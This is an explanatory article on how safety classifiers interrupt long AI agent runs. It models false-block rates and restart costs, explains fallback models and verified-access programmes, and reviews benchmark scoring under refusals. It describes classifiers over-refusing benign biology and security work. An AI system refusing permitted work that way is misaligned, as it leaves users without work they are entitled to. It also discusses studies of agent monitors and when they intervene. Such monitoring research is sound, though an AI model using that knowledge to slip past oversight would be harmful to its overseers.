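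These calculations combine the block rate from one set of tasks with the run length from another, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers may have very different rates. But the example shows that a guard can score above 98% on single steps and still interrupt a large share of harmless runs.

### The cost of starting over

Suppose that nobody has saved the agent's work, so each block forces it to start again from the first request. Let E_n be the average number of requests it needs to get n through in a row. It first has to get n − 1 through, which takes E_(n−1) requests on average, and then it sends one more. With probability p, the classifier blocks that request and the whole job starts over:

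E_n = E_(n−1) + 1 + p × E_n

Since E_0 is zero, solving this step by step gives:

E_n = ((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p

At p = 0.1%, a 500-request task takes about 650 requests to complete on average, and a 2,000-request task takes about 6,400. A task four times as long therefore needs almost ten times as many requests.

Saving the agent's state avoids most of these extra requests. If the agent saves its state every 50 requests and can resume from the last save, the task is split into 40 stretches. Each stretch takes about 51.3 requests on average, for a total of about 2,050.

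Saving also takes work. If each save takes as much work as c requests, saving every k requests adds c/k to the work per request. A block loses about k/2 requests of work on average, so a block rate of p per request adds another pk/2. The total is lowest when k is about √(2c/p). If p is 0.1% and a save takes as much work as one request, that means saving about every 45 requests.

Switching to a weaker fallback model avoids restarting the run, but the stronger model then does less of the work. If the fallback takes over at the first block and finishes the run, the stronger model answers only about 860 of the 2,000 requests on average.

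Experiments with agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings show how much false blocks reduce task completion when an agent can't recover from them. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent without a guard completed 61.87% of safe tasks. With a guard that had a false-positive rate of 26.76%, it completed 45.15%. When the guard also received the agent's camera image, the false-positive rate fell to 18.12% and the agent completed 50.67%. If every false positive made the agent fail the task, the expected completion rates would be 45.3% and 50.7%, both within 0.2 percentage points of the measured rates.

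### Blocks cluster in certain projects

The risk of a false block varies between requests. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested guards on six kinds of harmless work. One guard, a language model acting as a judge, blocked 17% of the work on instruction-following tasks and 51% of the work on coding problems.

Fable 5's blocks were also concentrated in certain subjects. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, counting the model's refusals as failures lowered its overall score on Vals AI's index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

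Vocabulary is probably one reason some projects get more false blocks than others. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety checks on long agent runs, attributes most false positives to security-related terms such as "webshell" that the detector wrongly flags as violations. A project that needs such terms will probably use them throughout, so all its requests will carry a higher risk of a false block than those of a calendar app.

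Some projects are blocked at the start, so the length of the run makes no difference. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to rewrite salmon, his laboratory's tool for measuring gene activity, in the programming language Rust. He had already moved several of the laboratory's other programs to Rust, mostly with Opus models. He submitted a detailed plan for salmon to Fable 5, which flagged it immediately. Anthropic was blocking almost all biology queries at the time, so the plan's subject very likely triggered the flag.

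Clustering changes the calculation. Suppose 100 projects need 2,000 requests each, and p is 0.001% in 95 of them and 2% in the other five. The average p is still about 0.1%.

| | All projects at 0.1% | The 95 quiet projects | The 5 troubled projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one false block | 86% | 2% | Practically 100% |
| Average requests needed, starting over after each block | 6,400 | 2,020 | About 18 quintillion |
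| Average requests needed, with a save every 50 requests | 2,050 | 2,000 | 3,500 |

Only about seven of the 100 runs now hit a false block, compared with 86 when every run had the same risk. But without saved progress, five projects will never finish. They make the average amount of work across all 100 projects extremely large and unrepresentative of any of them.

In general, for a given average block rate, unequal risks mean that fewer runs hit a block, but more work is repeated on average because of restarts. The simple formula therefore overstates how many users are blocked and understates how much work those users have to repeat.

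Short tests are a poor guide to long runs because the risk depends on whether blocks occur at random or only on certain tasks. Fable 5 hit a block in 20.9% of Terminal-Bench trials. If those blocks occurred at random, a task ten times as long would hit at least one about 90% of the time, but if they always occurred on the same tasks, the share of blocked trials could stay near 21% however long the tasks were.

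### Why starting over may not help

The figure of 3,500 requests for the troubled projects is still too optimistic because it assumes that a blocked request has a 98% chance of getting through when resent. But resending the same history usually triggers the block again, so Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to clear the conversation or remove the flagged turn before continuing.

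A saved state helps only if it leaves out the text that caused the block. Even then, the agent may need to read that text again for its task. In the earlier library update example, an agent that restarts from the first request may well reach the same bulletin and be blocked again. The chance of a block, p, is close to zero for most of the run but close to one at the bulletin, so restarting again is unlikely to help.

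*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of dependence for agents' own mistakes. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. AI companies could calculate the same ratio for blocks from their logs. A ratio near one would support the simple formula, and a high one would mean that users should change something before they try again.

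### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier flags 99% of the malicious sessions and 4% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented too. In a million sessions, the numbers would be:

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 39,996 |

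Of the 40,095 flags, 99 are correct, or about one in 400. If the harmless sessions were all runs of 500 requests with a p of 0.1%, the classifier would flag 39% of them, and about one flag in 4,000 would be correct.

Test sets can hide this problem because they probably contain much more misbehaviour than real traffic. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) presents a collection of coding-agent runs for testing how quickly monitors notice that an agent has started doing something unauthorised, which happens in 8.1% of the runs in its main test set. If 8.1% of sessions were malicious, more than two thirds of the hypothetical classifier's flags would be correct.

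A classifier can be worth running even when few of its flags are correct, because a missed attack can cost far more than a false block. In the example, the classifier makes about 404 false blocks for every malicious session it stops. If each false block costs a user $20 in lost time, the total is about $8,000, and stopping one serious attack on a hospital could easily be worth more than that. If each false block instead ruined an overnight run worth $500, the total would be about $200,000, and the attack would have to be much worse to justify the false blocks.

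The benefit is also hard to estimate. A blocked attacker may succeed with another model, so the company can't count the full damage of every interrupted attack as prevented. But malicious sessions may be rare partly because attackers expect the classifier to stop them, so removing it could attract more attackers.

### Setting a limit for the whole run

A company can also choose its threshold by looking at whole runs instead of single requests. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for verifiers, models that estimate after each step whether an agent is heading for a wrong answer. One of its methods records the worst score in each of a sample of successful runs, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would have crossed it. Each run counts as at most one false alarm, however many steps it has. *DreamGuard* (2026) sets thresholds for a safety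 guard in a similar way, using the highest risk score in each safe run, and allows fewer false alarms for blocking an action than for putting it on hold.

The full method also uses how the scores change during a run. After each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. If the estimate were exact, at most 1% of successful runs would ever reach a ratio of 100, no matter how long they lasted.

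On a set of question-answering tasks, the researchers set a limit of 40% on false alarms and compared three methods:

| Method | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Threshold based on each run's worst score | 12% | 36% |
| Full method | 31% | 78% |

Using the scores directly far exceeded the limit. The full method stayed within it and caught nearly as many failing runs. But a 40% limit would be useless for a safeguard on coding work, and stricter limits require more data. Under the researchers' formula, guaranteeing a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 299 successful runs, and a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000.

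Limiting the block rate across all runs doesn't prevent blocks from clustering in a few projects either. A classifier could meet a 1% limit while blocking every run in 1% of projects.

Long runs give a classifier more chances to catch misuse. If it caught 10% of harmful requests, and its misses were independent, it would still flag at least one request in 99.5% of attacks that needed 50 such requests. A company could therefore set a higher threshold for flagging each request and still stop most long attacks, but some of the damage might happen before the first flag.

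### Choosing the right moment to interrupt

A monitor can correctly flag a run that goes wrong but raise the alert at the wrong time. Felicia and colleagues tested a guardrail made of 847 text patterns, which flagged 86% of the runs in which the agent went wrong. More than three quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still doing harmless work. Only 23% of the runs it caught got their first alert at the first unauthorised step or within the next three, about the same as with random timing. An ordinary catch rate would include all of these runs as successes, regardless of when the alert came. Language models generated the runs from descriptions of incidents, and the runs average only about 13 steps, so the figures may not hold for overnight runs.

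Language models that act as judges also struggle to locate an agent's first mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested six of them on runs of up to 200 steps. The best judge found the first mistake in 26.8% of the software-engineering runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs, and the judges did worse as the runs got longer.

People may not agree on when to interrupt a run. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three trained annotators read the same 56-action debugging run and mark where someone should step in. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Their agreement was barely better than chance. This was only one run, and the annotators were looking for an agent in difficulty, which is probably more subjective than looking for an attack.

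Interrupting an agent can do harm even when the prediction behind the interruption is good. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict when an agent was about to fail. It scored 0.94 at separating failing runs from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of questions, this lowered the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Another model, GLM-4.7, lost at most about four percentage points.

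The researchers explain this with three quantities. Let f be the share of tasks that the agent would fail if left alone, r the share of those failures that the interruptions rescue, and d the share of would-be successes that they ruin. Interruptions increase the success rate only if:

f > d / (r + d)

In a household simulation, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interruptions would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time, and the interruptions helped slightly.

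A safeguard classifier has a different purpose, so lowering an honest user's success rate doesn't make it a failure. But the damage it does to harmless work is the same quantity, d. The researchers estimated their value of d from a pilot of only 50 tasks. A company that can run a model with and without its classifiers could measure d for long coding runs by giving both versions the same harmless tasks.

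## What can a user do when the stronger model is interrupted?

When a classifier blocks a run, the fastest official remedy is to let a weaker model continue. Keeping the stronger model takes more preparation, such as saving work or getting verified access, most of which has to happen before the run starts.

| Option | Effort | Delay | Cost | Privacy | Who finishes the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
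| Switch models automatically | None in Claude apps; a setting on the API | Seconds | The weaker model's rates, sometimes plus the blocked request | No change | A weaker model |
| Pause and decide | One setting | Until the user returns | Depends on the choice | No change | Whichever model the user picks |
| Restart from saved work | Regular saves and notes | Minutes | Rereading the project | No change | The stronger model, unless the same text triggers another block |
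| Get verified access | An application and stricter account security | Two days or more at Anthropic | A paid plan | Identity checks; the provider usually keeps the data | The stronger model, with fewer security blocks |
| Change provider or use an open model | New set-up and testing | Hours or days | New usage fees or hardware | Depends on who runs the model | A different model |

### Which model takes over in Claude Code

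A programmer who has never chosen a model in Claude Code usually gets Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. That model has its own classifiers, so fallbacks also affect people who never use Fable. The replacement depends on the model and the category of the block:

| Blocked model | Cybersecurity block | Biology block |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
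| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | No fallback |

Opus 5.5 also has a classifier for frontier AI development, and Opus 5 takes over those requests too, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Claude Code stays on the weaker model until the user picks another with `/model`. It also keeps the blocked request's effort level, which controls how much the model reasons. If Opus 5.5 was working at its default level, "medium", Opus 4.8 continues at "medium", although its own default is "high". The user can check the level with `/effort status` and raise it.

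To get a pause instead, the user opens `/config`, selects "Switch models when a message is flagged" and chooses "Ask each time". This suits someone who is at the keyboard. In an unattended script, Claude Code can't prompt the user, so the block ends the turn. Sub-agents can't prompt the user either, so with this setting a blocked sub-agent fails and the main agent has to decide what to do about the unfinished task. The same setting governs both, so a user can't have the main conversation pause while sub-agents switch models automatically.

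An administrator can accidentally turn off the fallback by omitting Opus 4.8 from the company's list of permitted models. Claude Code then can't switch to that model, so a cybersecurity block ends the request. On Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, the fallback works only if Claude Code can recognise both models from the names the company uses there.

Claude Code has another setting with a similar name, `--fallback-model`, which switches to a different model for one turn when the current one is overloaded or unavailable. It doesn't help when a classifier blocks a run.

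If the classifier blocks the first request, as in Famulare's "hello!" case, the user can start a session with `claude --safe-mode`. This turns off the project's standing instructions, connected tools and other customisations. If the block disappears, one of these probably triggered it. If it remains, Claude Code is still sending folder names and the project's version-control status, and either may be the cause.

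### Three ways to set up a fallback on the API

On the API, nothing switches until a developer arranges it. Anthropic offers three methods:

| Method | Where it works | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side fallback | Anthropic's API, and the Claude service that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud | Adds a setting to every request |
| Software kit (SDK) | Any platform | Lists the fallback models once and shares a small state record across each conversation |
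| Hand-written retry | Any platform | Detects the block, resends the request to another model and stays there |

Server-side fallback, still in beta, is the simplest option. With `fallbacks="default"`, the API uses the model that Anthropic recommends for the category of the block. A developer can instead list up to three models, in order, from those Anthropic permits for the blocked model. Listing models makes sense for a company that has tested its work on a particular model and doesn't want the replacement to change when Anthropic revises its recommendations.

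Any of these methods can fail under load. Suppose 40 agents run overnight, and a new security bulletin causes blocks in 30 of them within a few minutes. All 30 switch to Opus 4.8 at once. If that exceeds the company's rate limit for Opus, the API returns the original refusal and the name of a model to try later. A company that relies on fallbacks needs enough capacity on the weaker model as well as the stronger one.

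Server-side fallback doesn't work for batches, where a developer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. The developer has to pick out the blocked requests and resubmit them to another model. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback either.

### One blocked request, step by step

The agent that is updating a library overnight uses a harness that streams the answers and has server-side fallback switched on. The harness sends request 180, which contains the security bulletin, and this time the block arrives mid-stream.

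1. Fable writes "The bulletin affects the login code, so I'll start there" and begins a command. The classifier's score crosses the threshold, and Fable's output stops.
2. The API sees the category "cyber" and selects Opus 4.8. It adds a marker to the response that names both models and the category.
3. Opus receives the history and Fable's sentence. It continues from there and writes a complete command of its own.
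4. The harness throws away the half-written command before the marker and runs only the one from Opus.
5. In request 181, the harness sends back Fable's sentence, the marker and everything after it. It leaves out Fable's reasoning from the interrupted answer and the half-written command.
6. The API sends request 181 straight to Opus without trying Fable again.

The marker has to stay in its original position because the API uses it to check the reasoning on either side. Tools that run on Anthropic's servers are an exception to step 5. If such a tool returned a result before the block, the harness keeps the call and the result together. Otherwise, it drops the call.

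When a block arrives before any output, the API now marks the switch to another model at the start of the response. In June, the stream did not mark such a switch, so harnesses built from the June guide by Bricken and colleagues may need a change to handle it.

The software kit prevents the harness from running the fragment and keeps later requests on the fallback model. A developer who writes the retry by hand has to handle both.

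### Who pays for a blocked request

In June, Anthropic charged nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before any output. It now charges for such blocks in three categories: biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says free refusals make it cheap to probe the safeguards at scale, and that it chose the categories in which it measures few false positives. Blocks before any output are still free in all other categories, including cybersecurity.

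A false block on a container-hardening task adds no charge if it comes before any output appears, but a programmer writing code for an unusual AI chip pays for the blocked request even then. After a mid-stream block, the customer pays for the input and the output that has already appeared, whatever the category of the block. The customer also pays the normal rate for the fallback model's answer.

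The history would make that second charge expensive without a discount. Providers keep a processed copy of a long history, called a cache, so that the model doesn't have to process it again for every request. Each model needs its own cache. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing a five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading one costs a tenth of it. If Fable had cached 150,000 tokens of history, the first request to Opus would compare like this:

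| | Calculation | Cost in ordinary input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opus writes a new cache at full price | 150,000 × 1.25 | 187,500 |
| Anthropic applies the credit | 150,000 × 0.1 | 15,000 |

The credit covers only the history that Fable had already cached. The bulletin was new in request 180, so the company pays the usual price for it.

Server-side fallback and the software kit apply the credit automatically. For a hand-written retry, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a token, a code that comes with the refusal and that the harness sends back with the retry. The retry's instructions, history and tool list must exactly match those of the blocked request, except for any partial answer added for the new model to continue. The token expires after five minutes. A later retry still works, but without the credit. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* gives the same time limit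 for Amazon's Bedrock service.

If the exact match fails, the harness should eventually retry without the code, because paying more for one request is better than leaving the run stopped until morning.

### Saving work before a block

A fallback lets a run continue, but the user may prefer to resume with the stronger model or undo the weaker one's work. Both require a recent saved state, which for most coding projects is a commit (a snapshot of the files in version control). The earlier calculation gave an interval of about 45 requests between saves at a block rate of 0.1%, but saving at natural stopping points is usually more useful than following an exact interval. In the library update, the agent could commit each time it has moved one part of the application to the new version and the tests pass.

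A commit leaves out databases, software installed elsewhere on the machine and, usually, compiled files. Someone building an operating system from source should also keep the finished packages, or the agent may have to compile them again. Someone hardening a container can save an image of it before each change to its permissions.

Progress notes preserve information that isn't visible in the files. The Opus models can't read Fable's earlier reasoning, so a decision that Fable never wrote down disappears at the switch. A short file in the project could look like this:

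- **Done:** login and payment code moved to the new version; 212 tests pass
- **Left for later:** the export function, because it needs a database change
- **Tried and abandoned:** the automatic conversion tool, which broke the date formats
- **Next:** update the search page, then run the full test suite

The agent should write down its decisions and results rather than a transcript of its thinking, because asking for a transcript can trigger the classifier that guards against reasoning extraction. Anthropic says developers can still ask for a short explanation, the supporting evidence or a summary of the actions taken.

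A user can put security work in a separate run, so that a block there leaves the ordinary programming on the stronger model. In the example, one run could read the bulletins and check the vulnerabilities while another rewrites the application. The security work is no more likely to pass, because the same classifiers check both runs. The division also fits Anthropic's verified access, because an approval applies only to the workspaces (separate areas of a company's account) that an administrator selects, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*.

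### Alerts and a record of who wrote what

An unnoticed block can waste a whole night. Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to raise an alert when the counts diverge. But after one block, Opus may answer hundreds of requests without a new refusal, and those answers could hide another request that got no answer. For a single overnight run, it is simpler to send an alert whenever the final response has "refusal" as its stop reason, which means that no model completed the answer.

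The harness can also write the model's name into each commit message, taking it from the response because the request still contains Fable's name. If the harness makes an extra commit at every switch, no commit mixes the work of two models, and a reviewer can list everything Opus wrote. For costs, the detailed usage record lists each model's attempt separately, while the main token counts cover only the model that produced the returned answer.

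### Anthropic's verified access

People who regularly do security work can apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
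| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Every tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Fable isn't included, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, so an approved user gets the same abilities by choosing Mythos.

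Defense Access probably covers checking whether a known flaw is real for the company hardening its shop's container. A full attempt to break out of the container looks more like penetration testing, which is covered by Red Team Access. An individual developer can't apply for that tier, even to test a machine at home.

Individuals have to show a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, an organisation has to confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it needs phishing-resistant authentication and can no longer use long-lived API keys. A company with an overnight harness will therefore have to change how the harness logs in. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a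 program proves its identity and receives temporary credentials.

Anthropic must be able to keep the data of everyone in the programme, and by default its staff can review conversations that its systems flag. Organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans a version in which eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

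The Estonian engineer at techtipsy, who had gone to Claude Code for a one-line security fix, was put off by the wait, the passport check, the data terms and the possibility that Anthropic would reject him anyway. The two-day target is shorter than his post implies, but still much longer than a one-line fix should take. In *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, published on the German trade site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) identifies data retention as the delicate point, since a security analysis describes the weaknesses of a company's own product. Cornelißen also notes that Anthropic's usage policy permits security research on systems the user owns, and that a block alone doesn't mean the user has broken the policy.

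Approval doesn't remove every block. All tiers prohibit denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still stop permitted security work by mistake. The programme also doesn't change the biology and frontier AI classifiers. Life-science organisations can apply separately to the Life Sciences Verification Program.

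Several practical details can leave an approved company blocked:

- A company's Claude account and its API account count as separate organisations, and each needs its own application.
- On the API and on Enterprise plans, an administrator has to assign the access to a workspace or role. It can't go to the API account's default workspace.
- Approval covers work on the company's own systems. A consultant who hardens a client's container needs a further approval, which takes about a week.

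Anthropic can also reject applicants. An earlier version of its page lists possible reasons, including a main business outside defence, an identity it can't confirm, and customers that are mostly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak Access. Its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for approved defensive work inside a company. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security work and needs a separate approval. Red organisations are eligible for the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber and can seek another approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

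OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18 and to have an eligible paid plan, its Advanced Account Security and a physical security key. Existing users had until October 1, 2026 to meet these account requirements. In a company, members ask the owner of the workspace or API account to apply.

Approval alone changes nothing here either, because the Daybreak controls are off by default and an owner has to enable them. OpenAI says the programme doesn't remove all refusals, let members pass their access on to customers or include zero data retention by default. On Daybreak Red, API projects with zero data retention generally also need a system called Private Safety Processing.

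Verified users can lose access unexpectedly. OpenAI has asked some of them to verify again because of its own error and didn't guarantee that they would get access back. An overnight run that depends on Daybreak still needs saved work and an alert.

### Security products and reports of mistakes

Claude Security lets some companies use a stronger model for security work without joining a verification programme. It scans code for vulnerabilities, monitors projects as they change and tracks whether findings have been fixed. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to it in August 2026 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). According to Pogorelec, enterprise customers outside the programme can now use Mythos 5.2 there. The product could take over the search for flaws in the shop's code, but it doesn't replace an agent that builds an operating system or rewrites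 an application.

In *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, jakubfras suggests that users of OpenAI's models who want to scan their own code start with the Codex Security plugin and apply for Trusted Access only if the safeguards get in the way.

Users can also report false blocks. An Anthropic post from June, quoted in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (2026), directs them to `/feedback` in Claude Code, the thumbs-down button in the Claude apps and an appeal form for the API. It helps to include the time, the category, the model and what the agent was doing. For API blocks, the request ID lets Anthropic find the exact request. A report won't restart the interrupted run, but it may help Anthropic tune the classifier.

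### Using another provider or an open model

A company can move the task to another provider, but that provider may run similar classifiers. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, offers more independence. The engineer at techtipsy finished his fix with GLM-5.3 from a host in the EU. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to defend itself after the incident with OpenAI's agents. teiss cites this case as an example of how strict safeguards can hinder defenders.

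Some evidence suggests that these models are good enough for security work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. Their June tests didn't measure whether the model can work overnight on rewriting an application.

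Running such a model in-house keeps the code away from outside companies, but it takes a lot of hardware. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, puts GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need ten H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting the model from a host avoids buying the hardware, but the host then processes the code, so the company has to check where the data goes and how long the host keeps it.

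The company also becomes responsible for safety. A self-hosted model doesn't come with Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring, so nobody else will step in if the agent deletes the wrong database. Limited permissions and a separate test environment therefore matter more.

It is best to try the open model before a run depends on it. The company can take a commit from an earlier task, give the open model the same progress notes and compare its next few steps with the stronger model's. If the open model can't build the project or run its tests, the company will find out during the day, with the original run still intact.

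## How much is lost when a weaker model finishes the task?

Testers can measure how much an interruption reduces performance by running the same benchmark tasks with the stronger model, with the weaker one, and with a switch between the two. The result depends partly on how they score tasks that a classifier interrupted.

### Three ways to score an interrupted task

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The stronger model works through 80 of them without a block and passes 48. A classifier blocks the other 20, a weaker model takes over, and 6 of those pass. These invented results give different scores under different rules:

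| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every interrupted task as zero | 48 of 100 | 48% |
| Let the fallback model finish | 54 of 100 | 54% |
| Report untouched and mixed runs separately | 48 of 80, and 6 of 20 | 60% and 30% |

The 48% is the share of tasks the stronger model completes by itself. The 54% is closest to what a user with a fallback gets. The 60% leaves out 20 tasks that may be harder or easier than the rest, so it may not reflect the stronger model's true ability.

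To measure how much the interruptions lowered the score, someone has to run the stronger model on the same 100 tasks without the classifier, because none of these scores isolates that effect. If the model passed 60, the interruptions lowered the score by six points.

Evaluators of Fable 5 handled its refusals differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) let Opus 4.8 finish the refused tasks and published the combined scores. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

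### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long professional tasks, such as finding out why a payment service keeps failing. Snorkel AI's page for the current version, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, defines the pass rate as the share of tasks an agent completes in full. Automatic graders check the work against hidden reference answers.

When the benchmark's team tested Fable 5 in June 2026, the safeguards reportedly affected about 35% of the tasks. The safeguards flagged science tasks as "cybersecurity or biology", and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The team could later use Claude Code's logs to sort the runs. Huang (2026) wrote in the benchmark's announcement that the team had confirmed the "downgrade" of Fable 5.

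*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives these pass rates:

| | Fable 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that Fable 5 finished itself | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Tasks that switched to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | – | – |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% | – |

Fable 5's pass rate was 5.2 points lower on the switched tasks, but those tasks might have been harder. The pass rate of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, hardly changes when the switched tasks are included, so they were probably no harder for that model. This rough check makes the switch a more likely cause of the drop.

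The samples appear small, though. The article gives no task counts, but all three rates in the first row would fit 101 tasks, with 23, 24 and 16 passes, and the 17.6% would fit 9 passes in 51 tasks. If those are the real counts, chance would produce a gap of five points or more nearly half the time. The combined rate of 22.0% is slightly too high for these counts, and the same mismatch makes the 35% figure doubtful.

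The current version has 122 public tasks, and its leaderboard lists no Fable model.

### Why ARC Prize declined to test Fable 5

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 in June because Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to keep no test data, because its verified scores depend on puzzles that aren't public. If the puzzles leaked, a future model could train on them and score well without being any better at reasoning.

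False blocks therefore weren't the reason for the decision. ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could run the test without handing over the puzzles. By September, it had verified that Fable 5.1 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so the two organisations had evidently solved the problem.

### The same model under two sets of safeguards

In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 terminal tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two share a model, so Fable's stricter safeguards may explain the 5.1-point gap, but this isn't certain.

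Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in Claude Code at maximum thinking effort. Fable had 15 attempts at each task and Mythos had 10, for totals of 990 and 660. The extra attempts make Fable's score more precise but don't bias it.

The standard error, a measure of how much a score would vary by chance, was between 1.6 and 2 points for each model. For the gap between them, the errors combine like this:

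√(1.6² + 2²) ≈ 2.6 points

A 95% range for the gap extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 0 to 10 points. The real gap is probably within that range, but this test can't narrow it much further.

The calculation may overstate the uncertainty in the gap between the two models. Anthropic's standard errors match a formula that treats all attempts as independent, but both models attempted the same 66 tasks, so differences in task difficulty partly cancel out when their scores are compared. But 66 tasks are a small sample of what programmers do in a terminal, and the gap could be quite different on another company's project.

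Anthropic doesn't report how many of these attempts were interrupted, which matters because:

score gap = share of runs interrupted × average loss per interrupted run

Vals AI found a fallback in 8.6% of Fable 5.1's runs on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1. At that rate, the pass rate on interrupted runs would have to fall by 59 points to explain the gap, so almost none of them could have passed. This is hard to believe when another capable model finishes the work. Either the classifiers interrupted many more runs on the new test, which includes computational biology, or chance widened the gap. Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.1 at 57.9% on the public leaderboard, only three points below Anthropic's figure for Mythos.

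Anthropic reported that 20.9% of runs were interrupted in its Terminal-Bench 2.1 results for the June models. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Spread over the interrupted runs alone, that 3.7-point gap is a loss of about 18 points per run, although Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 when it did all the tasks itself.

Opus may have been unusually weak on the tasks that triggered the classifiers, or the handover itself may have hurt performance. But the standard error of the gap is about 2.3 points here, so the safeguards could have lowered the score by anywhere from zero to about eight points.

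Switching to a weaker model seems to have had very little effect on ordinary bug fixing in June. On SWE-bench Pro, a test built from problems in real software projects, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, so Fable's score would have been noticeably lower if Opus had finished many of the tasks. These scores predate July's stricter classifier.

### Interruptions scored as zero

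Anthropic's September table mixes scoring rules. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, this rule applied only to Fable 5. In all other cases, Anthropic let an Opus model finish the task.

This complicates the comparison between the two Fable models on AutomationBench, where the score rose from 17.1% to 31.4%. Some of the increase could come from the more lenient rule, but probably only a small part, because Fable 5 scored 17.4% in Anthropic's June table, where Fable scores generally included fallbacks.

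A fallback model can't always finish a blocked run. On Toolathlon, a test of office and data tasks, 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 runs switched to Opus 4.8, and the classifiers ended four more outright, which Anthropic counted as failures. If all four had passed, Fable 5.1's score would have risen from 77.8% to 79.0%. Opus 4.8 alone, without classifiers, scored 79.9%, so there is little reason to think the 11 switches lowered Fable 5.1's score.

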